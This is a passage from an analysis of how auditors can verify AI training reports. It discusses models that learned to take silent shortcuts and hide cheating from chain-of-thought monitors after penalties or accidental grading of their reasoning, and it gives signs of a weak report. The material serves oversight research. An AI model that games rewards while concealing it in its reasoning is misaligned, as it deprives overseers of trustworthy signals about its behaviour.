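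Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, reports that features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the model's solutions over the course of training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the same period, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone watching only that measure would have thought that the model was improving.

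Together, these figures suggest that silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. With 26% growth, it would have taken 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The figures come from a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so they don't measure Gemini 4 Argon itself.

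An auditor could not have found this mistake from a loss curve or a compute total, and a graph of the model's reasoning would have been misleading. The auditor would have known not to rely on that graph if the report had included one sentence disclosing that the penalty had affected the reasoning.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made errors similar to Google's. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, describes one that affected about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview and was at least Anthropic's second. Redwood worries that later models could inherit the effects if they learn from the reasoning of affected ones. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on reading its models' reasoning. OpenAI found that some of its graders, the models that score answers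 during training, had also been given the reasoning. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence on whether this did any damage.

An auditor can easily check for this mistake by reading what the graders received. If 8% of the episodes were affected, a random sample of 50 would have a 98% chance of containing at least one. But the auditor has to know to look for it, so a report should include a plain list of what went wrong in the run and what the developer did about it.

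### Would structural statistics fail in the same way?

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model that loses reward for writing about cheating may learn to hide the cheating. A developer could put similar pressure on a structural statistic by penalizing abrupt changes in the local learning coefficient or the sharpness.

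Penalising the statistic during training would probably ruin it as a measurement, because training can lower the number through changes to the weights that don't affect behaviour. For example, rescaling the weights can lower sharpness without changing what the model does. In theory, rescaling doesn't change the local learning coefficient, but training might instead find weights that lower the sampler's estimate without lowering the coefficient itself. Researchers don't seem to have tested this.

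Developers are unlikely to train directly against the coefficient for now because it would take too much compute. Estimating it once for a model of Heron's size takes about 100 chip-hours, and a run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Sharpness is a more immediate concern, since some training methods are already designed to find flat regions of the loss landscape to improve accuracy. A developer that used one should say so, because the method would partly explain the model's low sharpness.

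Pressure can also be indirect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment* used a routine penalty to keep a model close to its earlier self during reinforcement learning. The penalty wasn't aimed at the written reasoning, yet the models learned to cheat while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly. For structural statistics, the most likely source of indirect pressure is the staff. If every flagged change leads to three days of evaluations, engineers will gradually come to prefer data mixes and learning rates that produce fewer flags. They might do this without any wish to deceive, and the curves would become smoother even if the models were no safer.

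The best protection is to keep some measurements from the people who run the training. An auditor could compute a second statistic on probe data the developer hasn't seen, and disclose the results only after the run. If the developer's curve was flat and the auditor's wasn't, the developer's statistic had probably stopped being informative.

### Whether the auditor can judge

Checking Larkspur's four claims took only 42 staff-days, but finding the staff is harder. The work needs someone who understands large training clusters, someone who can run the sampler, someone who can evaluate dangerous capabilities, and an accountant. Frontier companies compete for the first three and can pay them more than an auditor can. Demand for these staff will also grow when Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028.

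People with these skills tend to know one another. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* has authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI for evaluations inside the company. Such collaboration is good for research, but a regulator that wanted an expert with no ties to any developer would have few candidates.

The UN brief cites this as a reason to build checks into hardware, which would depend less on an auditor's capacity and help where no third party has everyone's trust. Expert estimates of how long that would take range from two years to never. In the meantime, a regulator could test its auditors by giving them a transcript with a few planted errors, such as a false segment or a missing structural change, and publishing how many they found. A second auditor could repeat a random tenth of the work.

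An auditor has to keep some test material secret so that nobody can prepare for it, but the developer has a legitimate interest in proof that the secret tests aren't collecting trade secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. They suggest that both sides might agree on a set of public tests and use them to check what the secret ones measure. They offer this as an idea for further research, so for now the developer has to trust the auditor.

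### Signs of a weak report

Most readers will never see the evidence behind a report, but they can look for these signs:

- The compute total has no counting method and no separate line for discarded work, or it covers "the final run" without mentioning any others.
- The report gives a loss but not the text, the checkpoint or the number of bytes per token.
- Nothing went wrong. The largest K2 run returned to earlier checkpoints forty times, so a three-month run with no restarts or mistakes more likely had a poor record-keeper than a perfect crew.
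- The report says that the developer "found no evidence" of a problem, without saying how it looked or how large a problem it could have missed.
- The structural curves are flat, and the recipe has a later date than the start of the run or no date at all.
- Evaluations followed a flagged change, but the report doesn't identify the checkpoint that the developer tested or the day of the test.
- A graph of the model's written reasoning looks reassuring, and the report doesn't mention whether any grader or penalty had access to that reasoning.
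- The record stops at the end of pretraining, although the company is selling a model that went through months of further training.
- An auditor's name appears on the cover, but the report doesn't say who paid, what the auditor asked for and didn't get, or whether the conclusions rest on redacted material.
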